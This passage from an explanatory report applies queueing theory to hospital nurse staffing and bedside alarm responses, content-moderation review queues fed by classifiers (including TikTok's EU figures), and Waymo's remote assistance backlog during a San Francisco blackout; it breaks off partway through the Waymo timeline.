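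Erlang-R gets the timing right with two equations. R₁ is the expected number of patients with a doctor and R₂ the number between visits, if there were always enough doctors:

dR₁/dt = λ(t) + δR₂ − μR₁

dR₂/dt = pμR₁ − δR₂

The planner solves these for the day's arrivals λ(t) and applies the square-root rule to R₁ at each hour.

The original model does not limit the number of patients in the ward. *The restricted Erlang-R queue* (Yom-Tov, Sloothaak and van Leeuwaarden, 2026) extends it by adding a fixed number of beds. When these are full, the hospital either sends new patients to another unit or holds them in a queue outside. Holding them takes more staff, because every patient eventually comes in and a nurse inside may have nothing to do while patients outside wait for a bed.

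Yom-Tov and colleagues apply this to a ward much like Yankovic and Green's, aiming for no more than half of the calls for a nurse to wait. With 40 beds, the ward needs four nurses if it turns patients away when full, which happens to about 7 percent of them, and five if it has them wait for a bed. Much of this difference comes from rounding, since the formula gives 3.84 nurses in the first case and 4.05 in the second. The target of half is also far looser than the 5 or 10 percent that Yankovic and Green used.

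The finite-source model of de Véricourt and Jennings assumes that every bed is always full. In simulations by Yom-Tov and colleagues, it gave the longest waits for a nurse. A model that holds new patients until a bed is free gave shorter waits, and one that turns them away gave the shortest. They conjecture that this order is always the same but have not proved it. A planner who uses the simpler finite-source model for a ward with empty beds will therefore tend to overestimate waits and lean toward scheduling too many nurses.

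Capping the number of patients inside can shorten the total wait for those who need many visits from staff. They wait longer to get in, but they wait less for each visit because the inner queue is shorter. In one example, the cap helped patients who needed more than about six visits, while those who needed only one or two were better off without it.

### What the models leave out

All these models give urgent and routine calls equal weight, but nurses don't. Yankovic and Green found no formal priority rules at their hospital, but staff there did attend to some needs before others. Sülz and colleagues expect that, with priorities, cutting staff would barely lengthen the wait for critical care but would greatly lengthen all other waits. The average wait then overstates how long emergencies wait and understates the delay for routine care. Patients also differ in how much care they need, so Eimanzadeh,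 Gloede and colleagues (2018) set out to build those differences into staffing in *Accounting for patient heterogeneity in nurse staffing using a queueing-theory approach*.

The models also assume that nurses finish each task before starting another. On a real ward, a nurse may leave one patient half-washed to help another and have to resume the first task later, which adds work that none of the formulas include. According to studies that Yankovic and Green cite, direct care takes up only 30 to 60 percent of a nurse's time, and the rest is spent on work such as preparing medication, rounds with doctors and writing reports. Their model treats all of that remaining time as available, as if a nurse could always drop the other work at once.

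The largest gap is in the evidence connecting patients' waits to their health. Yankovic and Green cite research that links higher nurse staffing to fewer complications and deaths, and they note that some of these harms, such as failure to rescue a patient who is getting worse, depend on time. They also cite a study in which California's nurse-to-patient ratios did not bring the benefits lawmakers expected. Neither finding isolates the effect of waiting, since extra nurses also allow more time for each patient and may notice more. No accepted standard for a safe delay existed when Yankovic and Green wrote, and they based their 5 and 10 percent targets on hospital data, conversations with staff and a general wish for prompt care.

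Sülz and colleagues use the time until care arrives as a proxy for quality of care. They didn't measure how the infants fared, and they left a trial of the staffing method for a later study. Yankovic and Green tested their staffing levels against a simulation and didn't compare patients' health before and after a staffing change. Neither study tested whether shorter waits on these wards would make patients healthier, though this is plausible, especially for urgent calls.

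## How nurses respond to bedside monitor alarms

The ward models assume that a free nurse goes to the next patient who calls. This is reasonable for call buttons, because a patient who presses one usually wants something. But a bedside monitor sounds an alarm whenever a reading such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a set limit, and most of these alarms need no treatment. *Variations in Alarm Burden, Source, and Cause Across Inpatient Units* (2024) counted 7.9 million alarms in a year at one children's hospital, or 94 per patient per day. Video studies show that nurses answer most alarms slowly or not at all, and that understaffing is only part of the reason.

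### What 551 hours of video showed

For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed 100 children and their 38 nurses on one unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They matched 551 hours of video to the monitors' time-stamped records. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 (0.4 percent) were actionable, meaning roughly that someone needed to treat the child or consult a colleague.

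The researchers timed responses to alarms that sounded while the nurse was outside the room. The median was 10.4 minutes after statistical adjustment. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports how it varied:

| Factor | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal arrhythmia: 1.2 min | Anything else: 10.4 min |
| Nurse's assignment | One patient: 3.5 min | Two or more: 10.6 min |
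| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 min | A year or more: 8.8 min |
| Earlier alarm that needed intervention | Yes: 5.5 min | No: 10.7 min |
| Family at the bedside | Absent: 6.3 min | Present: 11.7 min |
| Type of patient | Complex care: 5.3 min | General pediatrics: 11.1 min |
| Time in the shift | Hour 2: 6.1 min | Hour 8: 14.1 min |

Only the nurse's assignment is an obvious queueing effect. Most of the other factors give a nurse some evidence of whether the child is likely to be in danger. For instance, a relative at the bedside can call for help if the child looks unwell.

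The nurses seem to have guessed well which alarms needed action. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that they reached those alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide made the same point in HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) and added that the delays had not endangered any patient. But 50 alarms are too few to rule out dangerous mistakes. Even if nurses had handled all 50 correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 6 percent.

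Nurses also had little choice but to skip alarms. The filmed children set off 21 alarms an hour each, so a nurse with three such patients would hear 64. If no clinician was in the room for 56 percent of them, as in an earlier study at the same hospital, the nurse would have to walk to a patient's room about 36 times an hour. At one minute each, these trips would take up 60 percent of the nurse's time and lead to an actionable alarm only about once every four hours.

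### What the statistical method can and cannot show

Bonafide, Localio and colleagues used an accelerated failure-time model, which statisticians developed for the time until an event such as the failure of a machine. Here the event is the nurse's arrival, and the model has the form

log T = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + random error

T is the response time and each x is a factor such as the hour of the shift. Because the model uses the logarithm of time, each factor multiplies the response time instead of adding a fixed number of minutes. Each extra hour of the shift multiplied the response time by about 1.15, so 6.1 minutes in hour 2 became 14.1 minutes in hour 8 (1.15⁶ ≈ 2.31).

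Including several factors at once lets the model compare alarms that are otherwise similar on the measured factors, but it can't adjust for unmeasured ones. Hospitals tend to give a nurse a single patient when that patient is very ill, so nurses with one patient may respond faster both because they are worried and because they have more time. The researchers treat the hour of the shift as a measure of fatigue, but by hour 8 a nurse has also had time to learn which child's monitor goes off for no reason, and may respond more slowly because of that. To separate these explanations, a hospital would have to assign patients or shift lengths at random.

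Nurses with one patient still took 3.5 minutes to respond, even though they had no queue of other patients' alarms to answer. Other work, a break, or a decision that the alarm could wait could explain some of that delay.

### Do recent false alarms slow nurses down?

Alarm fatigue means that staff who are exposed to many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or not at all. The evidence for it on real wards is mixed, and the Philadelphia researchers alone got two different results.

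For their earlier study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients, half in intensive care and half on a general ward, and 36 nurses for 210 hours. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded with no clinician in the room, the researchers counted the same patient's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half and to 90 percent of the alarms, followed by the response time from an accelerated failure-time model.

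| Non-actionable alarms in two hours | Intensive care: half / 90% | Modelled | Ward: half / 90% | Modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 / 18.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 / 25.0 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 / 22.5 | 5.3 | 11.6 / 44.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 / 32.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 / 63.8 | 15.6 |

In both units, the modelled response times rise from each group to the next, and both higher groups differ significantly from the lowest. On the ward, however, the observed median was shortest in the group exposed to the most alarms. The modelled slowdown there comes from very long waits, and the top group includes response times for only 58 alarms.

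The researchers' counting method may have contributed to this. If a nurse stays away for an hour while a monitor sounds 20 times, that one absence can count as up to 20 slow responses. Non-actionable alarms can also pile up because nobody has come to fix a loose sensor, in which case the slow response causes the alarms rather than the reverse. The study had too few patients and nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were, and the researchers described it as exploratory.

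The 2017 study could adjust for such factors, and it found no link between response time and the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' conclusion that chronic alarm fatigue, built up over long exposure, may matter more than recent alarms. Chronic fatigue would reconcile the two studies only if nurses with long exposure also happened to care for the patients whose monitors alarmed most in the 2015 study. A simpler explanation is that the earlier link came from differences between patients, which the later analysis partly adjusted for.

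Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast, which is consistent with the idea of chronic fatigue. But the study did not measure anyone's long-term exposure, and experienced nurses may be better at recognising harmless alarms. The 2017 result is the stronger evidence on short-term exposure because it comes from more patients and a better analysis, though it does not settle the long-term effect.

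Much of the other evidence comes from nurses' own reports. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles. In one study it describes, 93 percent of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies of any quality, and nurses' reports of exhaustion from alarms do not measure how much longer patients wait.

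In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to one of two alarm settings in a simulated ward. The group with 18 alarms addressed 69 percent of them, while the group with 11 addressed 87 percent. The group with fewer alarms also made fewer errors and rated the work as less demanding.

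The seven alarms that the researchers removed were all non-actionable, so the response rates are hard to compare. Someone who answered only the eight actionable alarms would score 44 percent in the first setting and 73 percent in the second without behaving any differently. Errors fell from 9.5 to 2.6 percent of the alarms addressed, which is better evidence that fewer alarms helped.

Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2021) reports that nurses responded to emergency alarms 15 to 59 percent faster during a study of a new phone alert system that also sent them fewer alarms. Because both the delivery method and the number of alarms changed, the gain can't be credited to either one alone.

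### Which alarms neonatal nurses answer

In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each infant has a private room. Nurses usually cannot see their patients from outside the rooms, but they carry handheld devices that receive critical alarms. A camera photographed the door of each room every five seconds. Over 2,369 hours, ten infants set off 5,967 critical alarms, and the cameras captured 91 percent of them.

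When the nurse was not already in the room, someone entered within 90 seconds for only 26 percent of alarms, with a median response time of 55 seconds. In a questionnaire, most of the unit's nurses described critical alarms as clinically relevant, but only 23 percent said they went to the room at once. Nurses first looked at their handheld device, checked the infant's waveforms on a screen and considered what they knew about the infant. If a nurse did all this and decided not to go, the cameras would have recorded no response.

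Joshi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a nurse responding were 1.47 times as high for a slow-heartbeat alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm, and 0.35 times as high for a ventilator alarm as for a low-oxygen alarm. If nurses responded to 26 percent of low-oxygen alarms, they would respond to about 34 percent of slow-heartbeat alarms and 11 percent of ventilator alarms from similar infants. Nurses were also more likely to respond to longer alarms.

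Differences between infants that these factors did not explain accounted for 30 percent of the variation. Nurses responded less to infants with chronic lung disease and more to those with acute problems such as sepsis. The infant with the most alarms, 1,573, had chronic lung disease and was by far the least likely to get a response. But another infant had 1,284 alarms and got more responses than average after adjustment for the other factors. With only ten infants this is weak evidence, but it suggests that nurses judged the patient's condition and did not just ignore the monitors that alarmed most often.

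The clues that nurses use differ between hospitals. Many of the Dutch nurses reported responding faster when parents were in the room, whereas the Philadelphia nurses responded more slowly when parents were there. A planner therefore can't assume that response patterns from one unit hold in another.

In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*, Schondelmeyer and colleagues (2019) observed nine nurses and documented 207 responses to alarms. When nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, 67 percent of the time they decided not to respond and did not check further. The most common reason was reassuring context, such as a medical team already being with the patient. Nurses judged that clinical intervention was necessary in only 14 of the 207 cases.

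### Test alarms on a working ward

Actionable alarms are so rare that researchers can film for hundreds of hours and see only a few dozen. A hospital can instead have a simulation team send a nurse's mobile device a critical alarm that appears to come from a real patient, while discreet observers time the response. The team already knows that the alarm is critical and when it began, so it does not need to review video to determine this.

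McLoone, McNamara and colleagues (2023) ran 59 alarm simulations, each of dangerously low oxygen, in the medical, surgical and intensive care units of a children's hospital, and interviewed the staff afterwards. AHRQ PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023), a summary on a US government patient safety site, lists four things that helped staff respond: a second notification to the nurse, teamwork among colleagues, a monitor visible from outside the room, and someone already at the bedside.

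Most alarm responses depend on more than the assigned nurse and the first alert. A queueing model that gives each nurse a fixed set of patients leaves out colleagues who happen to walk past. It may therefore overestimate the delay in responding to an obvious emergency, even if it models the nurse's workload correctly.

Test alarms measure how staff respond to a clearly critical alarm, but many real alarms are ambiguous. Frequent tests would also add to the alarms that need no treatment, so a hospital can't run them often enough to measure every shift and every type of patient.

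### A simulated intensive care unit

At the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference, Wang, Parshuram and Carter presented a computer model of the pediatric intensive care unit at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Simulated patients, nurses and doctors move around the unit's actual floor plan. The doctors make ward rounds, examine patients and do paperwork. If a nurse sends an emergency page during an examination, the doctor stops and returns to it later.

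The study compared three staffing scenarios for 23 bed spaces. All three scenarios had one doctor on the midnight shift, three in the morning and two in the afternoon.

| Scenario | Patients | Nursing | Average nurse utilisation | Response to alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | One nurse each | 46% | Under 1 min for about 85% of the day |
| 2 | 20 | 10 with their own nurse, 10 sharing | 61% | Over 1 min for 90% of the day |
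| 3 | 11 | One nurse each | 46% | Under 1 min for about 85% of the day |

These times are hourly averages for the whole unit. In the second scenario, they peaked at nearly four minutes during the third shift. All three scenarios had brief delays after shift handovers. Bed position made little difference.

Utilisation averages 61 percent in the second scenario, where ten nurses have one patient each and five have two. If the nurses with one patient are still busy 46 percent of the time, the other five must be busy about 91 percent of the time. Waits rise steeply at that level, so the delays probably fall mainly on patients who share a nurse, which the unit's average doesn't show.

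Doctors' response times, measured from the nurse's page to the doctor's arrival, depended more on the number of patients. With 11 patients, doctors reached 90 percent of emergencies within five minutes. With 20, more emergencies overlapped and long waits became more common, particularly in the second scenario. Adding nurses would not remove this second queue, because a nurse who arrives quickly may still have to wait for a doctor.

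The model is a proof of concept, and Wang and colleagues have not yet fitted it to real data. It has no admissions or discharges, and it represents how ill patients are only by how often their alarms sound. Its response times are also much shorter than those filmed in the Philadelphia intensive care unit, where nurses typically had one or two patients and the median response time to a potentially critical alarm was 3.3 minutes. The hospitals differ, but real nurses may also take longer because they decide some alarms can wait.

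### What a queueing model can represent

Priority classes can represent the preference for alarms that look urgent. Suppose nurses take urgent alarms first but finish whatever task they have started. If urgent and routine alarms take equally long to deal with, the standard priority model gives

mean routine wait / mean urgent wait = 1 / (1 − ρ)

At 80 percent utilisation, routine alarms wait five times as long as urgent ones. The Philadelphia nurses took almost nine times as long to reach other alarms as to reach lethal arrhythmia alarms. The formula gives that ratio at about 88 percent utilisation. The comparison is rough, because the observed times are medians and include walking, but it shows that a busy nurse who prioritises sensibly could produce a gap that large.

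Data from three Swedish emergency departments fit the priority model too. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms and found that staff confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed confirmation of high-severity alarms by one second, while only about five extra an hour slowed confirmation of low-severity alarms by the same amount. In a priority queue, extra load likewise delays mainly the lower-priority class.

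The priority model assumes that staff know which class an alarm belongs to, but nurses have to guess. If they mistake an urgent alarm for a routine one, a patient in danger goes to the back of the line. If urgent alarms wait 1.2 minutes and routine ones 10.4, misjudging one urgent alarm in ten raises the average wait for urgent alarms to only 2.1 minutes, even though one in ten of those patients waits more than ten minutes. A planner can include such errors in the model if the hospital has measured how often they happen, and test alarms are a good way to measure that.

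A model with abandonment can represent alarms that stop before anyone arrives. In the Dutch unit, half of the low-oxygen alarms that sounded when the nurse was not present lasted no more than 10 seconds, and three quarters lasted no more than 22. Even a nurse who set off at once would often arrive after the alarm had stopped. But in this model, an alarm goes unanswered only if it stops while the nurse is busy, whereas on a ward, a free nurse may hear an alarm and decide not to go.

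If nurses skip a fixed share of alarms at random, the planner can multiply the arrival rate by the share that nurses answer and use the usual formula, because random arrivals stay random when some are removed at random. The planner should also count visits rather than alarms, because one visit can deal with every alarm set off by a loose sensor.

Nurses do not skip alarms at random, because what they find on one visit changes how they treat the next alarm. They responded faster when an earlier alarm from the same child had needed intervention. Neither the standard priority model nor Erlang A accounts for the results of earlier alarms. If nurses also skip more alarms when they are busy, the share answered depends on the length of the queue, and the model must let staff adjust their checking to the load.

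Nurses' slowing over a shift is easier to model if the work itself takes longer, because a planner can use a different service time for each hour. But the video studies timed the delay before the nurse arrived, not the work at the bedside. A planner who applied the 15 percent hourly increase in delay to the service time would count reluctance or better judgement as extra work and schedule too many nurses late in the shift.

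The same data problem affects the response times. The 2015 study measured the time until the nurse entered the room or looked in, for any reason. If a nurse ignored an alarm and came 20 minutes later to give medicine, the alarm was recorded as having a 20-minute response time. Some of the long response times are therefore probably ignored alarms followed by a routine visit, and extra staff would shorten them only by making routine visits more frequent.

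The models and the theory of alarm fatigue also predict different effects from adding useless alarms. In a priority queue where nurses can interrupt routine work, extra low-priority alarms do not delay urgent ones. If alarm fatigue is real, those extra alarms make nurses trust the monitor less and respond more slowly to everything it reports, including emergencies. A hospital could then respond to urgent alarms faster by removing useless ones, even if it already had enough nurses to answer every alarm.

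## Content moderation, where a classifier feeds the reviewers

Nurses can't choose how many patients call them, but on a social media platform, software decides which posts reach human reviewers. This software, called a classifier, estimates how harmful each post is and handles most posts alone. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model the reviewers as a queue and ask which posts the classifier should send them. They cite Facebook's figures from mid-2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, which means each reviewer would have to judge about seven posts a second to cover them all.

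Researchers use the term "learning to defer" for this kind of problem, in which a classifier has to learn when to hand a case to a human. Most earlier work applies a fixed penalty for each human answer and assumes that the answer comes at once. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists managing human capacity among the problems this approach leaves out. Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed penalty with a wait that depends on how many posts the software has already sent to reviewers.

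### From a new post to a reviewer's decision

The model divides time into short periods, with at most one new post in each. The software sorts posts into types by features it can detect, such as a sensitive word. Each post has a harm value h, which counts for every period the post stays up and is negative if the post does more good than harm. The software has only the post's type to go on, but a reviewer who examines the post learns h. Each post has a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods in which people still view it. The lifetime acts as the response window, since a review after it ends changes nothing.

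In each period, the software makes three decisions:

1. It leaves the new post up or takes it down, based on the average harm of its type (classification).
2. It sends the post to the review queue or relies on its own decision (admission).
3. It picks the post that reviewers work on next (scheduling).

After a review, the post is shown or hidden according to its true harm, and the reviewer's answer joins the classifier's training data. Until then, the classifier's decision stands, so waiting is harmless if that decision was right. A patient who needs help, by contrast, gets none until a nurse arrives.

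### What mistakes and delays cost

Software that knew the average harm of every type would still get individual posts wrong. For a given type, the two possible mistakes cost, per period,

leaving posts up: E[max(h, 0)]

taking posts down: E[max(−h, 0)]

where E means the average over posts of that type. The software chooses the cheaper option, whose cost is r. A post that nobody reviews therefore costs rℓ on average over its lifetime, which Lykouris and Weng call the idiosyncrasy loss. Suppose 95 percent of videos have h = 1 and the rest have h = −1. Taking them all down costs 0.05 per video per period. If texts are evenly split between the same two values, either option costs 0.5, so reviewing a text prevents ten times as much loss per period.

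A post that waits d periods for review adds rd to the delay loss on average, up to a maximum of rℓ. By Little's law, the delay loss per period is at most r times the average number of posts waiting.

The classification loss arises because the software has to estimate the average harm of each type. If it wrongly leaves the videos up, the loss is 0.95 per period for each one instead of 0.05. The software can correct this mistake only with data from the posts it selects for review, a setup statisticians call selective sampling.

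### An admission rule that responds to the queue

Lykouris and Weng first assume that the software knows the costs of each type. Their algorithm, BACID (balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay), sends a new post of type k to review if

β · rₖ · ℓₖ ≥ Qₖ

where Qₖ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The left side is the loss that a review could prevent, scaled by β = 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ the longest lifetime. (This β has nothing to do with the safety margin in the square-root rule.) The right side stands for the delay that the new post would impose on others. For scheduling, the algorithm multiplies each type's queue by the rate at which a reviewer finishes such posts, and takes the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

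Lykouris and Weng use a simple case to show why reviewing nothing and sending everything to review both fail. One post arrives every period, and a single reviewer needs two periods per post on average. If r is 1 and each post has a lifetime of 400 periods, each post incurs a loss of 400 when nobody reviews anything. If the software sends every post to review, the queue grows until posts expire before the reviewer reaches them, and each new post also incurs a loss of 400.

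BACID admits a post only while 20 or fewer are waiting. The queue then stays at 20 or 21, and half the posts get a review, after waiting about 41 periods. The average cost per post is about 220, of which 200 comes from the unreviewed half and about 20 from delay. Even with no delay, the cost could not fall below 200, because the reviewer can see only half the posts. In this case a queue of one would keep the reviewer just as busy, because a new post arrives every period. A longer queue is useful when arrivals or staffing vary, since it gives reviewers work in quiet periods.

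The algorithm's guarantee concerns regret, which is its average loss per period minus that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark reviews posts without delay, but within each stretch of at most w periods it can review only as many as the staff could finish. Up to constant and logarithmic factors,

regret ≤ w√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + K

If posts stay relevant four times as long, the main term of the upper bound on regret only doubles, while the regret from reviewing nothing or everything can quadruple. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no deterministic rule with fixed criteria can keep regret below √ℓₘₐₓ/6 in every setting, so the square root is the best possible growth rate for such rules. The upper bound holds even if arrivals and staffing change in ways the software can't foresee. But it limits total harm rather than waiting times, so a platform that promised to review 80 percent of posts within an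 hour could not use it to calculate how many reviewers it needs.

In a simulation of 500,000 periods, nine reviewers worked in 4,000 of every 5,000 periods and two worked in the other 1,000. This was enough capacity to review 63 percent of the posts. Posts were of two types, one mostly harmless and one borderline. With a lifetime of 500 periods, the BACID formula admits a borderline post if no more than five others of its type are waiting, but admits a mostly harmless post only if no more than one other of its type is waiting.

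In the simulation, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five rules that ignored the queue did much worse. One of these used the arrival rates and staffing to send reviewers exactly as much work as they could finish on average. This put utilisation at 100 percent and left no spare capacity to clear a backlog. The simulation did not test a fixed threshold with a simple cap on the queue, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

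### Learning only from reviewed posts

Algorithms that have to learn the value of reviewing each type of content as they go often rely on optimism. They assign each type the highest value that the data allow, so that unfamiliar types get reviewed. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail when the reviews are also used to train the classifier.

In one simulation, the evenly split texts had a lifetime of 10,000 periods and the mostly harmful videos had a lifetime of 1,000. Videos began to arrive after 5,000 periods, when many texts were already waiting. Because videos have shorter lifetimes, the optimistic rule lets only about eight of them wait, compared with at least 35 texts. The reviewer always takes a post from the longer queue, so no videos were reviewed in 100,000 periods. The software kept estimating their average harm at zero and left them all up.

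The remedy, OLBACID, adds a priority queue with room for one post. If the software can't yet tell whether a type is harmful or harmless on average, it puts the next post of that type there when the place is free. It judges this by a range around the average harm found in n reviewed posts:

average harm ± σ√(8 ln t / n)

Here t is the current period and σ measures how much harm varies between posts. With σ = 1 and t near 10,000, about 90 reviewed videos would settle the question. In the simulation, OLBACID identified videos as harmful early on.

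Learning adds terms to the regret bound, chiefly Kℓₘₐₓ/√T, where T is the total number of periods, so the regret it adds per period shrinks over time. A further version, COLBACID, pools data across types with similar features and groups types that take about equally long to review. Its bound need not grow with the number of types, which matters because real posts come in too many types to learn about each separately.

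These results assume that reviewers are always right, that the platform knows each post's lifetime, and that the harm of each type never changes. Lykouris and Weng leave all three assumptions for future work. The last assumption could be a serious problem on a real platform. If users gave a harmless phrase a new and abusive meaning, OLBACID might already have a high-confidence estimate of that type's harm and no longer give the type priority for review.

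### The threshold sets the arrival rate

Existing moderation systems typically use two fixed thresholds, and posts whose estimated harm falls between them go to reviewers. By moving the thresholds, the platform chooses its reviewers' arrival rate. Suppose it receives 10,000 posts an hour and has ten reviewers who take three minutes per post. Erlang C gives these waits:

| Posts sent to review | Arrivals an hour | Utilisation | Mean wait |
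|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 160 | 80% | 37 s |
| 1.8% | 180 | 90% | 2 min |
| 1.9% | 190 | 95% | 5 min |
| 1.98% | 198 | 99% | 29 min |

A platform with long waits can therefore fix them without hiring anyone, by sending slightly fewer posts to review. The cost moves to the posts that no longer get a human check. Two platforms can have the same service level and very different error rates, so a target for waits can't determine the size of a moderation team unless the platform also sets a target for mistakes. (A hospital that widens its alarm limits makes a similar trade.)

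Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, treat the threshold as something to adjust continuously. In their model, the software should escalate a case if

expected cost of an automatic mistake > cost of a review + V(q + 1) − V(q)

where V(q) is the expected future cost with q cases in the queue. The difference V(q + 1) − V(q) is the price of making later cases wait. They prove that the best threshold rises as the backlog grows and falls when the classifier becomes less reliable. If the classifier deteriorates too far for the available staff, no threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing forever. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a similar system in which a chatbot handles tasks first and a human agent takes over when necessary.

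Under such a rule, arrivals slow as the queue grows, much as they do on a hospital ward. Erlang C would then overestimate the waits and leave out the extra mistakes the platform accepts to keep them short.

Reviewers' decisions also change later arrivals. A moderator's decision becomes training data for the classifier, unlike a nurse's decision to silence a false alarm. As the classifier becomes more certain about a type of post, it sends fewer posts of that type to review. The remaining posts may be harder on average and take longer to review, so a planner can't assume that service time stays the same when the arrival rate falls. Cutting the number of reviewers also reduces the supply of new training data. The same effects could occur with AI agents that ask for permission, if developers train them on the answers.

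### A load calculation from TikTok's figures

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them automatically, without human review. It had 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in the first half of 2024. The 2024 figure comes from an earlier report cited by Kroet (2024) in *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*. The law allows such cuts in principle. Virkkunen (2025) explained in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that it prescribes no specific resources for moderation but requires platforms to enforce their rules diligently.

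Removal totals from different periods are hard to compare. TikTok (2025) reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025, and Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* gives about 112 million for the second half. The later total includes comments for the first time, which probably explains much of the increase.

In the first half of 2026, 6.1 million removals (5.9 percent) were not automatic, or about 1,410 an hour around the clock. If each moderator works 40 hours a week, an average of 890 are on shift. With the 40 percent shrinkage that Moeke and Bekker cite for call centres, 534 of them are available.

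Moderators review posts they leave up as well as posts they remove, so the load depends on how long a review takes and what share of reviewed posts they remove. The table shows utilisation under different assumptions about both.

| Average review time | Half removed | One in five removed | One in ten removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9% | 22% | 44% |
| 2 minutes | 18% | 44% | 88% |
| 3 minutes | 26% | 66% | 132% |

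The same removal and staffing figures could come from a team that has little to do or one that can't keep up. To judge whether TikTok has enough moderators, a regulator would need to know how many posts they review and how long each review takes. The calculation also assumes that posts arrive at a steady rate and that any moderator can review any post. But TikTok assigns many moderators to particular languages, and Kroet reported that it had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish.

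For the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reports a median of 3.05 hours to act on users' reports of illegal hate speech. TikTok reviewed 88.7 percent of all content flagged by users within 24 hours. Random variation in short reviews can't explain delays that long. Under Erlang C, even a language team of two, busy 88 percent of the time with two-minute reviews, would have a mean wait of only seven minutes. The reports may wait behind more urgent work or for someone with the right language or legal knowledge, or the team may have a standing backlog. Across platforms, *Trading nuance for scale* found that automated moderation was associated with faster enforcement, and manual moderation often with longer delays. This may be partly because people get the harder cases.

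Researchers can study arrivals in more detail using the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions, but they have to be careful with its dates. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked eight platforms' data for the second half of 2025 and found problems at all of them. TikTok submitted its records a median of 17.6 days after the decisions and submitted none on 36 days. Daily counts of submissions would therefore show bursts and quiet days unrelated to moderators' work.

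The reports also show how much work it would take to check more of the automatic decisions. According to Social Media Today, 97.6 percent of TikTok's automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct. If that rate applies to all 105 million automatic removals, about 2.5 million were wrong. Moderators rechecking removals at random would have to review about 42 to find one mistake, and rechecking them all would mean 15 times as many cases as the removals that people did review. A classifier that accurately scored its own uncertainty could send moderators a much smaller sample with a higher share of mistakes.

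Users find some of the mistakes. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, which Agence Europe puts at 30 percent of those that users contested. That percentage doesn't measure reviewers' accuracy, because people contest the decisions they think are wrong and software probably made many of the contested decisions. Appeals that go to a human add to the queue later, like the return visits in Erlang-R.

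## Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs remote assistance agents who handle requests from its cars. A car may stop in traffic until an agent responds, whereas the classifier's decision applies while a social media post waits for review. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and the agents fell behind. Some cars stopped at intersections for minutes at a time, and one held up an ambulance.

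According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents respond when a car's software sends a specific request, and the software can reject their advice. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

### A routine check at thousands of dark signals

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The car then waits for the answer, which usually comes quickly.

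A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30 percent of the city. The table combines times from Waymo's filing with times from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) submitted with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and cars cross them without notable trouble |
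| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise well above the usual volume and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff first call Waymo's hotline about that car |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff call again about the car; at about this time, Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

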